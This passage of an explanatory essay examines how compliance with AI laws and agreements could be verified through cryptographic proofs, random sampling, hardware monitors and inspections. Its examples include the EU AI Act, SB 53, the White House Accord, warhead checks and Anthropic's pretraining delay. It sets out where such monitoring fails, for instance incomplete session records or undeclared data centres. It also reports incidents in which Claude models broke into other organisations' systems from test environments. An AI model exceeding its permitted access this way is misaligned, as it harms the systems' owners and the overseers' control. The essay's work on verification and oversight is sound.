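operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the figure would be 1.02 · 10^25. Developers do this arithmetic themselves, but it suits a proof better than most things in the Act. By the formula of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 37 random checks would have a 99 percent chance of exposing a developer that declared 15 trillion tokens and spread 17 trillion evenly over the run.

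However, the Act's recitals also count the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. A developer could generate that data on other machines and prove a correct figure for only the main training run.

The Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including its source code, rather than rely only on what the developer sends. A regulator with that power can accept a proof for one claim and still investigate the rest.

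### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessment and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger.

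The law doesn't require an outside audit. It relies on a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and protection for employees who report dangers. Companies may black out trade secrets in what they publish if they explain why and keep the full text for five years. A company could publish a fingerprint of the full text at the same time, so a court could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

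New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have no duties under it yet. The amended act closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it has four layers:

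1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The September text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls in place. They will also "aim" to hold the first board review by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external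 auditor*.

All of this is voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor can confirm that the contract was signed, so no cryptography is needed to check it.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but the company decides what is intended. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes a similar criticism, that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and the four layers don't provide for sending them to the government or the public.

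A proof could help with part of the audit. Suppose one control is a monitor that reads everything a model does and raises an alarm if the model tries to enter another system. The company commits to a record of every session, and the auditor picks 600 sessions at random and asks for a proof that the monitor ran in each. If the monitor was off in 0.5 percent of all sessions, the sample has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.995^600) of including at least one of them.

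But this works only if the record is complete. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. If the record covered only customer sessions, every proof could be valid and the auditor would still miss all four incidents.

The table sorts the main duties by what they rest on now and what a proof could add.

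| Duty | Who receives the information | What it rests on today | What a proof could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: training-data summary | The public | The developer's own account | The summary matches a committed dataset. |
| EU: technical documentation | Regulators, on request | The developer's own account, which the Commission can investigate | The stated size and architecture match the committed weights. |
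| EU: 10^25 threshold | The Commission | The developer's own estimate | A declared training run stayed below the limit. |
| SB 53: report on a new model | The public | The developer's own account, sometimes with outside evaluators | A stated test score came from the released weights. |
| SB 53 and RAISE: safety framework | The public | The developer's own account | Very little. A fingerprint can fix the wording. |
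| All three laws: incident reports | Regulators | The developer's own account | Very little, because the main worry is an incident that nobody reports. |
| Accord: outside audit | The company's board | An auditor the company hires | A stated control ran on a committed set of sessions. |

### Openness and security between states

A government can send investigators to a company on its own territory, but it can send them to a rival state only if the rival agrees, and the rival has good reasons to refuse. The openness a state needs to show that it is keeping an agreement may also make it less secure, or at least its leaders may believe it does. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the *transparency-security tradeoff* in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published at Oxford in 2025.

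Suppose two states agree not to train models above a certain size. To show that its military data centres comply, each would have to let the other learn where they are and what they compute, information that would be very useful for spying or an attack. If both refuse, each must assume the other may be cheating, and they may never sign an agreement that would benefit both. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma. They also cite a hopeful precedent from towards the end of the Cold War, when new ways to verify missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

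The tradeoff is worse for some agreements than for others. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, because a joint institution normally shows its members what it does with their contributions. They think rules about what data centres may compute can't be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then, since weapons move around and armies won't let rivals inspect their software.

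These estimates deliberately rest on pessimistic assumptions, for example that states will use AI for their most secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. A method that reveals only whether a state complied would be very valuable under those conditions.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear inspectors face a starker version of this problem. A treaty may require a country to dismantle a certain number of warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that the objects it presents are real warheads. But a picture of the inside of a warhead would reveal its design.

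Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). The inspectors first get a reference warhead that they have reason to believe is genuine, for instance by taking one from a randomly chosen deployed missile. They then only need to check that the other objects match it.

A machine sends neutrons through the object, and detectors behind it count those that get through. The counts alone would form a picture of the warhead, so the host country secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts to bring every detector to the same total if the warhead is real. For example, if a real warhead lets about 1,200 neutrons reach one detector and 4,100 reach another, the host loads the first with about 3,800 counts and the second with about 900. The inspectors then read about 5,000 on every detector and see no picture.

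The random variation doesn't reveal how many of the counts came from neutrons either. If the preloaded counts vary in the same way as neutron counts, the total varies like any count with an average of 5,000, whatever the split between the two. The typical variation is the square root of 5,000, or about 71. If somebody has replaced part of the warhead with another material and 1,500 neutrons reach the first detector instead of 1,200, the reading is about 5,300, which is too far from 5,000 to be chance.

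The host could also load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, it has to supply two supposedly identical sealed sets, and the inspectors decide at random which goes behind the reference and which behind the object. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, that set ends up behind the reference half the time and gives the wrong reading. With enough repetitions, cheating is almost certain to fail, as it was for Peggy with the two balls. Glaser, Goldston and two colleagues later showed that the method works, using metal cubes in place of warheads.

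This method of checking warheads has an advantage over proofs about AI models, because nobody has to turn the object into equations or trust a computer. But it only compares objects with a reference, so a false reference would invalidate the results. It also covers only the objects that the host country presents, so a country could pass every test while hiding other warheads.

AI makes the second problem worse. A dismantled warhead is gone, but anyone who deletes a model's weights may have another copy.

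### Cryptography with guards and cables

Proposals for checking AI agreements therefore combine cryptography with physical controls. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme in which states would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. States could send sensitive records there for checks that reveal only the result. Harack and colleagues concentrate on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms.

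MIRI's working paper proposes using devices on network cables to record a data centre's work, then rerunning random samples of it. The data centre's owner keeps the recorded traffic. The other side receives only hashes of the traffic and, after each rerun, an answer in a format both sides have agreed on.

The design assumes that the state under inspection may work with all its companies to break the rules, and that the inspecting state may use the equipment to steal model weights. Neither state will trust a chip the other has made, so a signed report from trusted hardware would not convince both sides. MIRI instead suggests building the recording devices with several simple processors from different suppliers and comparing their hashes. An attacker would have to corrupt all the processors in the same way to deceive the inspectors.

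Hashes don't help if someone runs an extra cable around the device. So both sides would watch who enters the building, what they touch, whether the cabling stays the same, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would also occasionally open some of the equipment. MIRI wants all this to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

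As with sampled proofs, the system doesn't have to catch every violation if the penalty is large enough. But a state that is caught could blame a technical fault. With 3 million checks a day and one innocent mismatch per million, inspectors would get three false alarms a day. MIRI therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly deep investigations to establish whether an error or a person was responsible.

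A limit on total computing would be simpler to monitor, but MIRI doesn't think it would be enough. Monitors could learn little from the total about whether a state ran an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign. MIRI considers this the hardest violation to detect, because the model itself is legal.

States are still far from anything like this. One recent step is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic's chief executive welcomes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

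### Claims that something did not happen

States mainly want restraint from each other, so most of the claims they need to check are negative, such as that a state trained no model above an agreed size or ran no forbidden program. Harack and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof" for such claims among the main difficulties of verification. One secret training run can disprove such a claim, but an honest state can't produce any object or record that proves it.

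Within a known building, the parties can turn a negative claim into a positive one by accounting for everything. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, each of which manages about 4 · 10^14 useful operations a second. In 30 days, the chips have 7.2 million working hours between them. If committed records explain 7 million of those hours, the remaining 200,000 allow at most

> 200,000 · 3,600 · 4 · 10^14 ≈ 2.9 · 10^23

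operations. That is less than 3 percent of the EU's threshold, so no large training run can have taken place there in secret that month.

Suppose the state has another 10,000 chips in a second, undeclared building. Those chips would pass 10^25 operations in 29 days. Every proof from the first building would still be valid, and better cryptography wouldn't reveal the second, because a proof covers only computation that somebody has committed to.

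Satellites can also help by finding large data centres, and intelligence agencies can follow investments in chips and power plants. But this second building would draw only about 14 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre. Records of chip sales would also have to be very good, because if the country owns a million such chips, 10,000 are only 1 percent of them. If 3 percent of its chips break down every year, the government could report an extra 10,000 as broken and keep using them, unless inspectors insisted on seeing each one.

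Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will learn to spread one training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a state wouldn't need even one building of that size.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve weight security and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and many other outlets covered the announcement, but they were repeating Amodei's statement, so their coverage doesn't make the delay more certain.

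StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether anyone could tell if the pause was "safety-washing". Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and need its computers for the later stages of their training anyway, in which case it would give up very little by pausing.

To confirm the announcement, an outsider would need at least six things:

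1. **The original schedule.** If Anthropic had published a fingerprint of its plans in October, it could now reveal them and show that the run was due in November. A fingerprint made today can't show what the company planned two months ago. Without one, somebody has to read old contracts and internal messages.
2. **A definition of the run.** The delay applies to the next model's pretraining and not to all research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Someone has to decide how large an experiment can be before it counts as the start.
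3. **A list of all the computers Anthropic uses.** This includes rented ones. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips they supplied.
4. **Records of what those computers did.** Ideally, independent devices would have recorded the work since November. An auditor could then test by sampling whether the chips were answering customers, training existing models or pretraining a new one.
5. **Evidence that no other computers did the work.** No proof can supply this.
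6. **Evidence of the reasons.** The company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining and other frontier work to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports. An auditor could check that against staff records. That no incident prompted the delay is another negative claim, and an auditor would have to read the incident logs and question employees.

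Anthropic could still make one part of the claim provable, because the run hasn't started. Pretraining normally begins with random weights. Suppose the company generates them from a number that an independent public lottery draws on 4 January 2027. Nobody can know that number in December, so a run that starts from those weights can't have begun in December. The statement would be:

> The prover knows weights W0 and WT such that the number drawn on 4 January generates W0, the committed training procedure turns W0 into WT, and Com(WT) = c.

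The lottery number shows that the training run started after a certain date, whereas an ordinary commitment shows only that something existed by a certain date. A full proof of this statement isn't feasible for a model of that size, but Anthropic could commit to its records during training and let auditors check samples of them.

The result would still leave a large gap, because Anthropic could have trained a different model in November and used that model's text to train the new one. The lottery number also can't show that the run was meant to start earlier.

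People with access to the company could check most of the list sooner than any proof could. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They could look at the computing clusters' schedule, ask staff what changed in November, and watch the run begin in January. Everyone else would have to trust their report. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. That depends a lot on whether evaluators may publish findings the company dislikes.

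Another commenter on LessWrong expected an employee to speak out if the pause were fake. California law makes that somewhat more likely because it protects employees who report certain dangers. It also bans misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and a false statement about the pause might well break that ban. These rules make lying riskier for the company, but they don't give outsiders a way to check its claim.

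Amodei also proposes legislation with "speed limits" on self-improving AI systems and rules for pacing frontier development. Such a law would have to apply to companies that don't want to slow down. It would therefore need to define when a training run begins, require a register of computers, and make companies keep committed records from the first day, because nobody can reliably create those records afterwards.
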